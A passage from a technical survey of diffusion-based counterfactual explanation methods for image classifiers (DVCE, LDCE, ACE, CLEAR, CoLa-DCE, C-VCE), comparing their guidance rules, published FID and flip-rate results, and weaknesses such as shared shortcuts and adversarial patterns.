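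However, Augustin and colleagues combined three ordinary classifiers with three robust ones and found that exchanging the robust model changed the images no more than a new random seed did. This result is inconclusive because all three robust models were trained on ImageNet and may rely on the same features. Counterfactuals for the apple variety Granny Smith provide stronger evidence. They contained written text, a shortcut from the training images, when the robust classifier itself was being explained, but not when the same model assisted in explaining two ordinary classifiers. The explained classifier therefore seems to have some influence, although the robust model's smaller share could also account for the difference.

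In 2022, Augustin and colleagues published realism scores and ratings of the images by 20 people. These results can't be used to evaluate the cone projection, because for these comparisons they explained a robust classifier, which doesn't need it. People found 62% of the images meaningful, which is evidence for the other parts of DVCE.

### LDCE: keeping the parts where two gradients agree

LDCE, Farid and colleagues' latent diffusion method, replaces the robust classifier with the diffusion model's own implicit classifier. Both it and the explained classifier estimate how the image should change to become a more probable member of the target class. LDCE calls their agreement "consensus" and proceeds as follows at each denoising step:

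1. Predict the noise with and without the target label, and take the difference as the implicit classifier's direction.
2. Decode the clean estimate, apply the explained classifier and carry its gradient back to the compressed code.
3. At each position of the code, measure the angle between the gradient and the difference from step 1.
4. Keep the gradient where the angle is at or below a threshold, and set it to zero elsewhere.
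5. Rescale the remaining gradient and use it to guide the prediction without the label.

Suppose the implicit classifier's direction is (1, 0) at two positions, and the explained classifier's push is (0.8, 0.6) at one and (0.6, 0.8) at the other. The angles are 37° and 53°, so with a threshold of 45°, LDCE keeps the first push and deletes the second. LDCE uses the implicit classifier only to select pushes, not to add one of its own, which is the main improvement over DVCE. The rescaling redistributes the guidance instead of reducing it. If a quarter of equally strong pushes remain, each becomes twice as strong.

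Farid and colleagues tested the filter on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with two diffusion models, one that takes class labels and one that takes text:

| Diffusion model | Consensus filter | FID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | no | 21.70 | 98.4% |
| Class labels | yes | 14.03 | 83.1% |
| Text | no | 38.0 | 98.5% |
| Text | yes | 21.0 | 84.4% |

The images became much more realistic, but about one in seven no longer changed its label. In the 2023 version of the paper, this compared well with DVCE, which had an FID of 23.94 and a flip rate of 84.0%. The version published in 2024 changes DVCE's figures to an FID of 15.1 and a flip rate of 99.6%, but leaves LDCE's unchanged. By the later figures, LDCE's images are only slightly more realistic than DVCE's, and it flips far fewer labels. Its advantage is that no second classifier influences the image.

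A smaller threshold makes the filter stricter, and Farid and colleagues set it by hand after looking at a few examples for each dataset. They used 45° to 50° for ImageNet. For CelebA-HQ they used 55° in 2023 and 90° in 2024, and a 90° filter deletes only pushes that point against the implicit classifier. Each comparison also uses only the few numbers stored at one position of the code, so passing the filter is weak evidence that any single push is meaningful. If a position held three numbers and the two directions were unrelated, about 15% of positions would pass a 45° threshold by chance, and half would pass at 90°.

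To check whether the visible changes drive the decision, Farid and colleagues restored the original image in finished counterfactuals, one 64-by-64-pixel region at a time. The target-class score fell most when they restored regions that LDCE had visibly edited, for example in a picture where it had turned a poodle into a dalmatian. This rules out an adversarial pattern confined to the background, but not one in the same region as the dalmatian's spots.

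### ACE: searching through the denoiser

ACE, the method that Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie proposed in 2023, does not compare gradients at all. It carries out an ordinary adversarial attack but places a diffusion model between the image and the classifier, so that the classifier only ever receives a denoised version. The search repeats four steps, 50 times in total:

1. Add noise to the current image, up to step 5 of 50, and denoise it again.
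2. Compute the classification loss on the denoised image, and add a penalty for distance from the original.
3. Back-propagate through the five denoising steps to the current image.
4. Shift the pixel values according to the sign of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method.

Changing a pixel can lower the classification loss only if it also changes the denoised image. If the denoiser removes a pattern, the gradient in that direction is close to zero, so the search does not build the pattern up. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise a tenth of the way through has a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. A shift of 0.01 per value, about a thirtieth of that, can be enough for an adversarial example. A changed mouth is large enough to survive the noising and denoising.

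ACE uses only five coarse denoising steps, which makes the exact back-propagation that DiME avoided practical. Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE ran 3.6 times as fast as DiME. On CelebA smiles, ACE with the L1 distance had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME, and nearly all the labels changed. These figures include a final repainting step that restores the original image outside the edited region.

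An ablation suggests that some of the changes still exploit the denoiser. Jeanneret and colleagues passed the results of the search through the diffusion model once more, without repainting. When they used the same coarse steps as in the search, 99.97% of the smile images kept the target label. With the full sequence of finer steps, only 93.4% did, and the figures for age were almost the same. The researchers expected a drop because the search had used the coarse steps, but a real smile should remain after either kind of denoising. It seems that about one in fifteen of the label changes depended on details of the particular denoiser used in the attack.

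ACE also works less well when the classes differ a lot. With the L1 distance, it flipped 47% of labels between sorrel horses and zebras, 77% between cheetahs and cougars and 85% between two breeds of cat. The L2 distance, which permits broader edits, raised these rates to 81%, 95% and 97%. Farid and colleagues complain that ACE leaves ImageNet photographs almost unchanged, so viewers have trouble finding the relevant feature. Both problems are to be expected with so little noise. Jeanneret and colleagues used only five steps out of fifty so that the denoising would not change the original class by itself, but this makes it hard to make large changes such as adding stripes to a horse.

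### CLEAR: weakening only the opposing part

CLEAR, the flow-matching method that Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, weakens the classifier's push u only where it opposes the generator's velocity v. With u∥ for the part of the push along the line of v and u⊥ for the part at right angles to it, the rule is

β = −cos(u, v)/τ, limited to the range from 0 to 1

new push = u⊥ + (1 − β) · u∥

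where the sensitivity τ is 0.5. Take a velocity of (1, 0) and a push of (−0.28, 0.96). Both have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.28 and β is 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. CLEAR keeps 44% of the opposing part, −0.28 × 0.44 = −0.12, and all of the rest. The new push is (−0.12, 0.96).

In the example, CLEAR then scales the push up to its cap, which is the length of the velocity, and the code moves in the direction (0.87, 0.99). The direction would have been (0.72, 0.96) if CLEAR had kept the whole push, and (1.00, 1.00) if it had removed the opposing part completely. The rule mainly affects how fast the code moves towards a clean image and hardly changes the sideways movement.

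Zeng and colleagues' tests on CelebA-HQ smiles also covered a gentler and a stricter version of the rule. The last column counts how many labelled attributes, such as make-up or glasses, changed per face according to a separate network:

| Treatment of the opposing part | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 4.47 | 99.7% | 2.16 |
| Weaken it, τ = 1.0 | 4.28 | 99.7% | 1.71 |
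| Weaken it, τ = 0.5 | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| Weaken it, τ = 0.25 | 2.54 | 95.2% | 1.33 |
| Remove it | 3.66 | 95.6% | 1.63 |

The middle setting is clearly the best on this task. Removing all opposition to the generator did not give the most natural images, as it should have if opposition were simply harmful. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the opposing part contains useful information about the target class. This makes sense, because the noisy code still contains much of the original photograph, which the generator tends to restore, so a push that turns a closed mouth into a smile has to oppose the generator.

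They also expected conflicts to become rarer as the target class emerged, but conflicts became more frequent towards the end, though usually weaker. In changes such as horse to zebra, the conflicts were strongest at the start. Conflict therefore seems to depend on how much of the picture has to change, and it is a poor test of whether a change is adversarial.

CLEAR also leaves unchanged the part of the push at right angles to the velocity. Most of an adversarial pattern would probably lie in that part, because almost any direction in a code with thousands of values is nearly at right angles to the velocity. The limit on the size of the push, the restriction to one region of the image and the generator's later steps may suppress such patterns, but the ablation does not test for them. It supports the narrower conclusion that CLEAR's rule prevents excessive editing of faces.

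### Does agreement with a generator make a change meaningful?

LDCE, ACE and CLEAR all rely on a generator to separate meaningful changes from meaningless ones. A generator learns which images are common in its training data, and LDCE's also learns which images go with which labels, but a generator can learn these patterns without learning what a label means. If the generator and the classifier being explained were trained on the same photographs, they may have learned the same shortcuts.

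Augustin and colleagues found several such shortcuts in ImageNet. Photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, often show an angler holding the catch, and counterfactuals for "tench" contained human hands and faces. Counterfactuals for "bee" contained flowers without a bee. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet labels would likely also associate "tench" with hands, so LDCE's filter would probably let through changes that add them. This is desirable if the classifier does respond to hands, because the user then learns about the shortcut, but it also means that a feature can pass the filter without belonging to the class.

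The diffusion model can also make changes beyond those directed by the classifier's gradient. If smiling faces in the training data usually have high cheekbones, a model that completes a half-formed smile may raise the cheekbones as well. The final image then looks the same whether the classifier responds to cheekbones or only to the mouth. LDCE's filter does not prevent this, because it controls the classifier's gradient and not the changes the diffusion model makes in response.

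The opposite error is to suppress a feature that the classifier does use. For example, an X-ray classifier might respond to the grain of one hospital's scanner. A generator that smooths out the grain would remove it from every counterfactual, leaving only anatomy. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can suppress the classifier's signal. They recommend generating several counterfactuals from different random noise, because a feature missing from one may appear in another. That helps if the suppression varies with the noise, but not if the generator can't produce the feature.

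The lower flip rates may be a sign of this. LDCE flipped the classifier's decision on 98.4% of the ImageNet photographs without the filter and 83.1% with it. The lost flips could have been adversarial or could have depended on real features that the diffusion model does not associate with the class. FID and the flip rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

These filters raise a deeper disagreement about what an explanation is for. An adversarial pattern changes the classifier's output, so a filter that hides it makes the explanation less complete in a strict sense. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites work that puts faithfulness to the model's decision process before plausibility. Bender and colleagues argued in 2025 that a poor-quality counterfactual that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses is worth more than a polished one that does not. The filters make most sense when the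 aim is only to find changes that a person could recognise and that would alter the decision. Hiding the noise is then reasonable, as long as the user knows that the classifier may also respond to things the images do not show.

A classifier's score can jump erratically even between realistic images, so Bender and colleagues' method, SCE, runs its search on a smoothed copy of the classifier. A year later, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) used SCE as its example of gradient-based searches that often produce adversarial noise, and proposed a method that edits images without gradients.

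The most convincing checks change the suspected feature with a different method and then rerun the classifier. Farid and colleagues noticed that LDCE added glasses when it made faces older. Using a separate text-guided image editor, they added glasses to 50 young faces, which moved the classifier's output 7.6% towards "old", and removed glasses from 50 old faces, which moved it 8.7% towards "young". However, the editor is also a generative model and may have aged the faces slightly while adding the glasses.

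Jeanneret and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing the classifier on photographs taken without a generator. ACE's images had suggested that frowning makes the classifier more likely to label a face "old", so they photographed a person with and without a frown, and the frown changed the label from "young" to "old". The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. This evidence comes from only a few photographs.

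## Limiting the change to a few of the classifier's own features

The tests with glasses and frowns started from a feature that somebody had noticed in a counterfactual image. Such a feature is harder to notice when many things change at once. If a method turns a photograph of a hen into one of a cock, the comb, feathers, colours and ground may all look different, and the viewer can't tell which change altered the label. LDCE's consensus filter doesn't help, because any number of features can pass it.

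Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024) extended LDCE in *CoLa-DCE* so that only a few features guide the edit. They argue that a counterfactual should change as few features as possible, not just as few pixels. The features they use are the channels of the classifier being explained. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, processes an image through layers of filters that respond to particular patterns. One filter might respond to red, fleshy shapes and another to speckled feathers. A channel is one filter's output, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each location. VGG16, one of the networks they tested, has 512 channels in each of its late layers.

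CoLa-DCE treats each channel as one concept, whereas Oueslati and colleagues use attributes that people have named. Using channels requires no labelled attributes, and the channels are part of the classifier being explained. But channels have no names, so someone has to work out what each one responds to.

Motzkus and Schmid, in *Concepts Guide and Explain Diffusion Visual Counterfactuals*, a shorter workshop version from 2025, list five channels for the change from hen to cock. Channels 49, 108, 65 and 243 have gradients of 11.75, 6.53, 6.22 and 4.78, which means that stronger responses in them would raise the score for "cock". Channel 39 has a gradient of −4.7, so its response would have to become weaker. CoLa-DCE produces such an explanation as follows:

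1. Find the most similar reference photograph to which the classifier gives a different label, and use that label as the target class.
2. Compute how the target-class score depends on each channel of one layer, and keep the k channels with the strongest influence.
3. Optionally, keep only the locations where the gradient of a chosen channel is large.
4. Run LDCE, but block the classifier's gradient in all other channels and locations.
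5. Lift the limit on channels for the last 50 denoising steps.
6. Show the finished image with example patches and a location map for every chosen channel.

### Choosing the target class

For LDCE's ImageNet targets, Farid and colleagues randomly pick one of the four classes closest to the current one in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. This rule uses only the class names, so two photographs of hens have the same candidate targets even if one looks much more like a cock.

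Motzkus and colleagues start from the individual photograph x. They describe it by a code κ(x), taken from inside the classifier f, and search a reference set for the nearest photograph x′ with a different prediction:

x′ = the reference image with the smallest d(κ(x′), κ(x)) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

target class = f(x′)

Here d is the distance between two codes. The rule uses the classifier's predictions, not the true labels, so a cock that the classifier mistakes for a hen cannot supply the target for a hen.

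The simplest code is the list of activations, the numbers in the chosen layer. The alternative is a list of relevance values, which also take into account how the later layers use the activations. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way to calculate them. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the classifier's output and works backwards. Each unit k divides its relevance R among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

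R(i ← k) = R(k) · a(i) · w(i, k) / Σ a(h) · w(h, k)

In this formula, a(i) is the activation of lower unit i, w(i, k) is the weight of its connection to unit k, and the sum runs over all the units that feed k. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3 and has received contributions of 4, 3 and −1, which add up to 6. It passes down relevances of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to its own relevance of 3. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

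The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, but Bach and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the values meaningful. They describe another rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no part of the picture can count against the class. The proportional rule avoids this, though it needs an adjustment when contributions nearly cancel out and bring the denominator close to zero.

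In their code, Motzkus and colleagues stop the backward calculation at the chosen layer. Relevance can lead to a different target than activations do. Suppose a layer has one channel for grass and one for plumage, and a hen on a lawn produces activations of 5 and 2. A cock on gravel produces 1 and 2, and a lawnmower on a lawn 5 and 0. Judged by activations, the lawnmower is closer to the hen, at a distance of 2 compared with 4 for the cock. Suppose also that the later layers give grass a weight of 0.1 and plumage a weight of 2. The relevance values are then 0.5 and 4 for the hen, 0.1 and 4 for the cock, and 0.5 and 0 for the lawnmower. Judged by relevance, the cock is closer, at a distance of 0.4 compared with 4 for the lawnmower.

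### Ranking the channels

Once the target is fixed, CoLa-DCE computes the gradient of the target-class score with respect to every number in the chosen layer. It adds up the gradients of each channel over all locations and takes the absolute value of the sum:

influence of channel j = | Σ ∂(target score)/∂A(j, location) |

where A(j, location) is the activation of channel j at one location. The k channels with the highest values become the concepts. Because of the absolute value, a channel that has to become weaker, like number 39 in the hen example, can be among them.

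One weakness is that the method sums the gradients before taking the absolute value, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. For example, a channel that responds to red might have a gradient of +3 on the hen's head, where more red would raise the score for "cock", and −3 on its body, where more red would lower it. These sum to zero. A second channel with gradients of +1 and +1 has a sum of 2 and ranks higher, although the classifier is three times as sensitive to the first channel at both locations. Taking the absolute values first would give 6 and 2 and reverse the ranking. Motzkus and colleagues did not test this alternative.

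Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found a related problem in Grad-CAM, a popular method for making saliency maps. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average of its gradients over all locations. Draelos and Carin showed that this average hides differences in sign between locations, so the map sometimes highlights places the network did not use. They also found that averaging does no harm if the network averages each channel over the whole image and then applies a single fully connected layer, because each channel's gradient at the last convolutional layer is then the same everywhere.

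This exception probably doesn't cover CoLa-DCE's experiments. VGG16 has separate weights for different locations after its last convolutional layer. ResNet18, another of the tested networks, averages over the image, but Motzkus and colleagues took their channels from a slightly earlier layer. Cancellation is possible in both networks, but it is unknown how often it removes an important channel.

### Blocking the other channels

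A pixel affects the target score through all the channels of a layer. By the chain rule, its gradient is a sum with one term per channel, and CoLa-DCE keeps only the terms of the chosen channels. Suppose channels 49 and 108 are chosen, and a pixel's gradient consists of 0.20 through channel 49, −0.06 through channel 108 and 0.10 through a channel that was not chosen. The full gradient is 0.24, and CoLa-DCE keeps 0.14.

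The restricted gradient then replaces the full one in LDCE, including in the comparison with the diffusion model's own direction. CoLa-DCE recomputes the gradient at every denoising step but chooses the channels only once, from the original photograph. If it chose them again at each step, the concepts could change along the way, and the finished image would no longer come with a short list of concepts. The disadvantage is that a channel may start to matter only once the edit is under way. For example, after a comb has formed, its texture may influence the classifier, but a texture channel that had little influence on the original hen stays blocked.

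Limiting the classifier's guidance to five concepts also doesn't guarantee that only five features of the image will change. A pixel change that strengthens channel 49 will usually affect other channels that respond to similar patterns, and the diffusion model can still make changes of its own.

The optional limit on locations assumes that each feature should change in one place, or that its gradient is about equal in equivalent places. A comb, for example, makes sense only near the hen's head. For each chosen channel, CoLa-DCE sets the gradient to zero wherever it falls below a threshold. If the gradients at four locations are 0.1, 0.2, 2.5 and 3.0 and the threshold is 1, only the last two locations can still guide the edit. Removing weak gradients can also reduce side effects, because they would otherwise add small changes all over the image.

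### Showing what a channel responds to

Knowing that channel 49 has to become stronger doesn't help a user. CoLa-DCE therefore illustrates each channel with concept relevance propagation, a method Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) described in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. The method runs the backward calculation of Bach and colleagues, but at the chosen layer it sets the relevance of all channels except one to zero. This produces a pixel map for that channel alone. In one example, Achtibat and colleagues separated the evidence for "dog" into a map for fur and a map for eyes, and found that the fur contributed more.

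They then search a collection for the images in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction, and cut out the relevant patches. Earlier work usually picked the images with the highest activation. The two sets can differ, because a channel may respond strongly to something that has little effect on the output. In a version of VGG16, the images with the highest activations suggested that a group of filters detected white strokes, but the images with the highest relevance showed that the network used these filters mainly for white lettering, including watermarks on photographs of safes.

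The location maps in CoLa-DCE are the thresholded gradient masks, enlarged to the size of the photograph. They show where a concept was initially expected to change, so the user still has to compare the two images to find out whether it did change there.

### Results on ImageNet

Motzkus and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's validation photographs. They used 90% of them as the reference set and generated counterfactuals for 1,000 of the others, covering all classes. The explained classifiers included VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. CoLa-DCE used 20 concepts. The table also includes LDCE with the new target rules but without a limit on concepts, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

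| Classifier | Method | Target rule | FID | L1 distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | LDCE | WordNet | 55.46 | 12,458 | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | LDCE | activations | 59.12 | 12,456 | 93.6% |
| VGG16 | LDCE | relevance | 45.56 | 12,443 | 95.6% |
| VGG16 | CoLa-DCE | relevance | 44.43 | 13,915 | 82.1% |
| ResNet18 | LDCE | WordNet | 55.86 | 12,518 | 84.6% |
| ResNet18 | LDCE | activations | 57.46 | 12,502 | 96.0% |
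| ResNet18 | LDCE | relevance | 46.28 | 12,465 | 95.7% |
| ResNet18 | CoLa-DCE | relevance | 44.86 | 13,933 | 84.6% |
| ViT | LDCE | WordNet | 59.48 | 12,533 | 83.3% |
| ViT | LDCE | activations | 53.75 | 14,024 | 91.3% |
| ViT | LDCE | relevance | 53.24 | 14,028 | 91.7% |
| ViT | CoLa-DCE | relevance | 53.21 | 14,003 | 84.7% |

Most of the improvement in FID came from the choice of target. The relevance rule used to choose it lowered FID by 9.9 points for VGG16, 9.6 for ResNet18 and 6.2 for ViT. The limit of 20 concepts lowered it by another 1.1 points for VGG16 and 1.4 for ResNet18, but only 0.03 for ViT. These smaller gains may come partly from failed attempts, since an image that has changed too little to flip its label tends to stay closer to the original photographs.

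The relevance rule also raised the flip rate by 8 to 11 percentage points, as expected, since a nearby class requires less of a change. But choosing an easier target doesn't make a method better at explaining a given pair of classes. Someone who wants to know why a hen was not labelled "peacock" gains nothing from learning how it could be labelled "cock". With only two classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling", there is no choice of target, so this part of the improvement would disappear.

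Activations were a less reliable guide. They raised the flip rate about as much as relevance did, but for VGG16 and ResNet18 the FID was worse than with WordNet. Motzkus and colleagues report that some targets had no meaningful connection to the original class, as with the lawnmower in the example above.

The concept limit lowered the flip rate by 13.5 percentage points for VGG16, 11.1 for ResNet18 and 7.0 for ViT. Motzkus and colleagues attribute this drop to a weaker gradient, because the method blocks most of the channels. However, LDCE rescales the classifier's gradient at every step. If CoLa-DCE kept this rescaling, a smaller gradient would not necessarily change the image less, and the drop would come from the gradient's direction. The method has fewer ways to raise the target score through 20 channels than through 512, and the diffusion model may be unable to draw some of the changes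 required.

Limiting the concepts did not make the pixel changes smaller either. The L1 distance rose by 12% for both VGG16 and ResNet18 when the limit was added, though the limit probably did not cause the increase. CoLa-DCE also lowers the weight of the penalty for distance from the original, from 0.3 in LDCE to 0.01, because a high weight can remove new features again during denoising. A lower penalty should allow larger changes.

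The ViT rows also support this. For ViT, the distance had already risen from 12,533 to about 14,000 with the new target rules, before any limit on concepts, while the same rules did not change the distance for the other two classifiers. All twelve values are close to either 12,500 or 14,000. This may be because all the rows near 14,000 used the lower weight, but the published settings neither confirm this nor rule it out. A fair test of the concept limit would use the same weight in both methods.

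The L1 distance is also a crude measure for latent diffusion. Farid and colleagues warn that it includes fine details that the decoder fills in, which are not part of the search for a counterfactual. On ImageNet they measured 12,375 for LDCE and 6,453 for DVCE, which works directly on pixels. Much of the distance in the table may therefore come from compressing and restoring the photograph.

### Fewer concepts and fewer locations

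Motzkus and colleagues also varied the number of concepts for VGG16, using a later layer than in the table. Fewer concepts gave a lower FID and a lower flip rate. Ten concepts, about 2% of the layer's channels, were still enough to flip more than 75% of the images to the target class. The FID with ten concepts was also better than LDCE's, though that comparison may again include the benefit of the new target rule.

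The effect is visible in the versions Motzkus and colleagues made of a photograph of a water ouzel, a small bird, with "red-backed sandpiper" as the target. They used 10, 50, 100 and 300 concepts. With few concepts, the bird stayed in place and its features changed. With several hundred, or with LDCE, the composition changed too, and an upside-down bird grew out of the upper part of the original one. A viewer could learn little about the classifier from a picture like that, even if its label is correct.

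Limiting the locations lowered the FID further and slightly reduced the flip rate. In the published examples, the differences from the original became sparser or more concentrated on one feature. This supports the idea that the two limits work together, since without a limit on locations, a channel for red patches can add red wherever the gradient is slightly positive. But the mask, like the list of channels, is based on the original photograph, so if the target requires a longer neck, the new head may need to appear outside the mask.

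### Checking whether the chosen channels changed

In the 2024 paper, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether the edit affected the intended channels. They computed each channel's relevance for the original and the counterfactual image and took the absolute difference. They then divided the sum of the differences for the k chosen channels by the sum of the k largest differences in the layer. A ratio of 1 means that the chosen channels are the k whose relevance changed most.

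If five channels have differences of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and the method chooses the first and third, the ratio is (8 + 4) / (8 + 5) = 0.92. Two channels picked at random would have an average total of 8 and a ratio of 0.62. In the actual test, the chosen channels scored clearly higher than randomly chosen ones for both VGG16 and ResNet18, but below 1. Motzkus and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy, since changing one feature affects several channels that encode similar things.

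The result confirms that the guidance reached the channels it targeted, but random channels are a weak baseline. The ranking picks channels to which the target score is sensitive, so their relevance would probably change a lot in any successful counterfactual, including one made by LDCE without a limit. Computing the same ratio for LDCE's images would show how much the blocking adds. The ratio also doesn't measure how many other channels changed. In the example, it would still be 0.92 if there were a hundred more channels with differences of 3.

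### A brambling mistaken for a junco

Motzkus and colleagues suggest using their method to investigate a classifier's errors. In their example, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, as a junco, an American bird. They generated a counterfactual with "brambling" as the target label and looked at which concepts had to change. By their reading, the bird lacked an orange chest and a blue-grey head, its feather pattern needed to be slightly different, and its head and beak looked too much like a junco's.

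They conclude that the photograph shows an unusual brambling and recommend adding more such birds to the training data. The diagnosis is plausible, and the list of concepts makes it more specific than a pair of images would. But it rests on one photograph and on people's interpretation of the example patches. They did not retrain the classifier or test it on other bramblings with pale chests.

LDCE's counterfactuals suggested that ResNet-50 failed to recognise young bald eagles because their heads had not yet turned white. To test this, Farid and colleagues collected 50 photographs of such eagles from the internet, and the network got 88% of them wrong. When they retrained its last layer on half of the photographs, the error rate on the other half fell by 40%. The same procedure would show whether a missing orange chest accounts for the brambling result.

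### When a channel has more than one meaning

The brambling diagnosis, like every CoLa-DCE explanation, assumes that a channel stands for one concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity, but write in the same paper that concepts are generally encoded by sets of filters. In one of their examples, a VGG16 filter that responds to watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles and can openers also helps the network recognise the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spiders' webs. If CoLa-DCE chose this channel for the target "puma", the example patches might show only whiskers, even though faint white lettering could strengthen the channel just as well.

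Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. To check whether the channel had two meanings or responded to a feature that both classes share, they compared which channels of the previous layer contributed to its response for each class. The two patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.47, below their threshold of 0.5, so they counted the channel as having two meanings.

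They then split it into two channels by removing from each the connections that mattered mainly for the other meaning. A third channel corrects for the connections the two share, so the network's output stays the same. Across all such channels in the layer, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation for its own class and −9% for the other, while the second had 125% and −21%. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) had earlier separated the meanings of a single unit by tracing which parts of the network activate it in each case. CoLa-DCE could in principle use such separated channels, although the method of Hesse and colleagues handles only two classes at a time.

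The opposite problem is that several channels can share one meaning. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of filters that all respond to buttons, but the network uses them to make fine distinctions. Two filters for round buttons count as evidence for "remote control" and against "laptop", and a filter for keyboard layouts does the reverse. A viewer might describe all of them as "buttons", so twenty channels can correspond to far fewer than twenty recognisable features, or to more if some channels have several meanings. The value of k is easy to control, but it is a poor count of the features that have changed in the picture.

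A more recent approach replaces the channels with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a longer list in which most entries are zero. This is meant to give each entry a single meaning. *SCALE* (2026) uses this technique to make counterfactuals of tissue samples from cancer patients. It expands 1,536 numbers that describe a piece of tissue into 12,288 features and illustrates each feature with the pieces of tissue that activate it most.

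*SCALE* steers towards a feature using the average of the complete codes of those example pieces. This average also contains other features that often occur alongside the intended one, so the new image may acquire them too. Hesse and colleagues add the more general objection that a sparse autoencoder only approximates the original network. An explanation based on it may miss something the classifier uses.

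### The last 50 steps

CoLa-DCE drops its concept limit for the last 50 denoising steps and uses the complete gradient from all channels. LDCE starts at step 191 for ImageNet, so these steps make up at least a quarter of the process. Motzkus and colleagues justify this by arguing that the last steps only refine details such as edges. They report that these steps raised the flip rate, left the FID about the same and caused no visible change in meaning.

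Lifting the limit for the last 50 steps weakens the link between the listed concepts and the decision. If a label changes only during those steps, channels outside the list may have changed it. Some of them might respond to fine feather patterns, which a viewer could notice but would not find in the explanation. If there is no visible change, a label that flips this late closely resembles the effect of an adversarial example. A simple check would be to keep the limit throughout and report the flip rate, or to record the step at which each label changes.

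Motzkus and colleagues don't rule out adversarial patterns, but argue that they are unlikely because such a pattern would have to match the diffusion model's own direction and then remain after decoding. They consider the concept limit a further safeguard, but it isn't applied in the last steps, when a pattern is most likely to remain. They accept that shortcuts shared by the classifier and the diffusion model could get past these safeguards, but regard these shortcuts as real features of the dataset that the example patches make easy to find.

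The method also depends on the images the diffusion model can generate. Motzkus and Schmid expect poor results for images unlike its training data. The list of channels would still be correct, since it comes from the classifier alone, but the picture would not show what the channels represent. Generating 1,000 counterfactuals took about 16 hours on one graphics card, or nearly a minute per image. The balance between a small change and a high flip rate also requires tuning.

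### Are the explanations easier to understand?

Motzkus and colleagues say a main advantage of CoLa-DCE is that its explanations are easier to understand, but they support this with example images and did not test it on people. The closest evidence comes from Achtibat and colleagues, who tested the same kind of display for ordinary predictions. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the photographs. Participants without special training saw explanations and decided whether the border had influenced the prediction. A separate group of 25 people was assigned to each of the five explanation methods.

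With concept maps and example patches, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed, and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. Grad-CAM, the next best method, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. Guessing would give 50%. Participants still rated the concept display as the least clear of the five. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that the amount of information overwhelmed some participants.

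A CoLa-DCE explanation contains even more, since the user also has to compare two photographs and relate their differences to as many as 20 sets of patches. The border was also a single, obvious fault that the participants knew to look for. No one has tested whether people could find an unknown fault among 20 channels, or whether they would do better with the two photographs alone.

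## Using concepts that people have named

A method can avoid the work of interpreting channels by starting with named attributes, such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" or "streetlight". It can then explain a result in a plain sentence, such as "adding glasses moved the classifier's output towards 'old'". Users can also ask what would happen if the same face had a beard, whether or not a method would have selected that feature by itself.

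A list of named concepts may omit something the classifier depends on. CelebA's 40 labels include lipstick and earrings, for example, but not background colour. If smiling portraits tended to have lighter backgrounds and a smile classifier had learned this, no combination of the labels could express it. CoLa-DCE, which takes its concepts from the classifier itself, could at least select a channel that responds to light backgrounds.

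### A concept layer inside the denoising network

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for an attribute that people have labelled. In a bird classifier with such a layer, the first part of the network might estimate a probability of 0.9 for a hooked beak and 0.1 for a crest. The second part then predicts the species from these numbers alone. A person can overwrite one of the estimates and see whether the prediction changes.

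Oueslati and colleagues put a concept layer in the middle of a diffusion model's denoising network. Their method, C-VCE, works on a compressed code of the image. The first half of the network turns the noisy code into an internal summary, and a small classifier, the concept head, estimates the probability of each CelebA attribute from that summary. The second half predicts the noise from the summary and the attribute values. Training jointly reduces the errors in the noise and attribute predictions.

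C-VCE adds a smile as follows:

1. Add noise to the code of the photograph, up to step 200.
2. Predict the noise twice, once with the network's own attribute estimates and once with "smiling" overwritten by 1.
3. Exaggerate the difference between the two predictions.
4. Compute an edit mask from a classifier's gradient.
5. Use the exaggerated prediction inside the mask. Outside it, use a noise value that leads back to the original photograph.
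6. Take one denoising step, return to step 2, and decode the code into an image at the end.

Step 3 uses the classifier-free guidance formula with a weight of 3, but with the prediction from the network's own estimates in place of the prediction without a label.

The word "bottleneck" is a little misleading, because the second half of the network receives the summary as well as the attribute values, and other connections carry image details around the concept layer. This helps preserve the person's identity, but it also means the labelled attributes only partly determine the picture.

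### The anchor and the mask

The noise value that leads back to the original is

anchor noise = (xₜ − √aₜ · x) / √(1 − aₜ)

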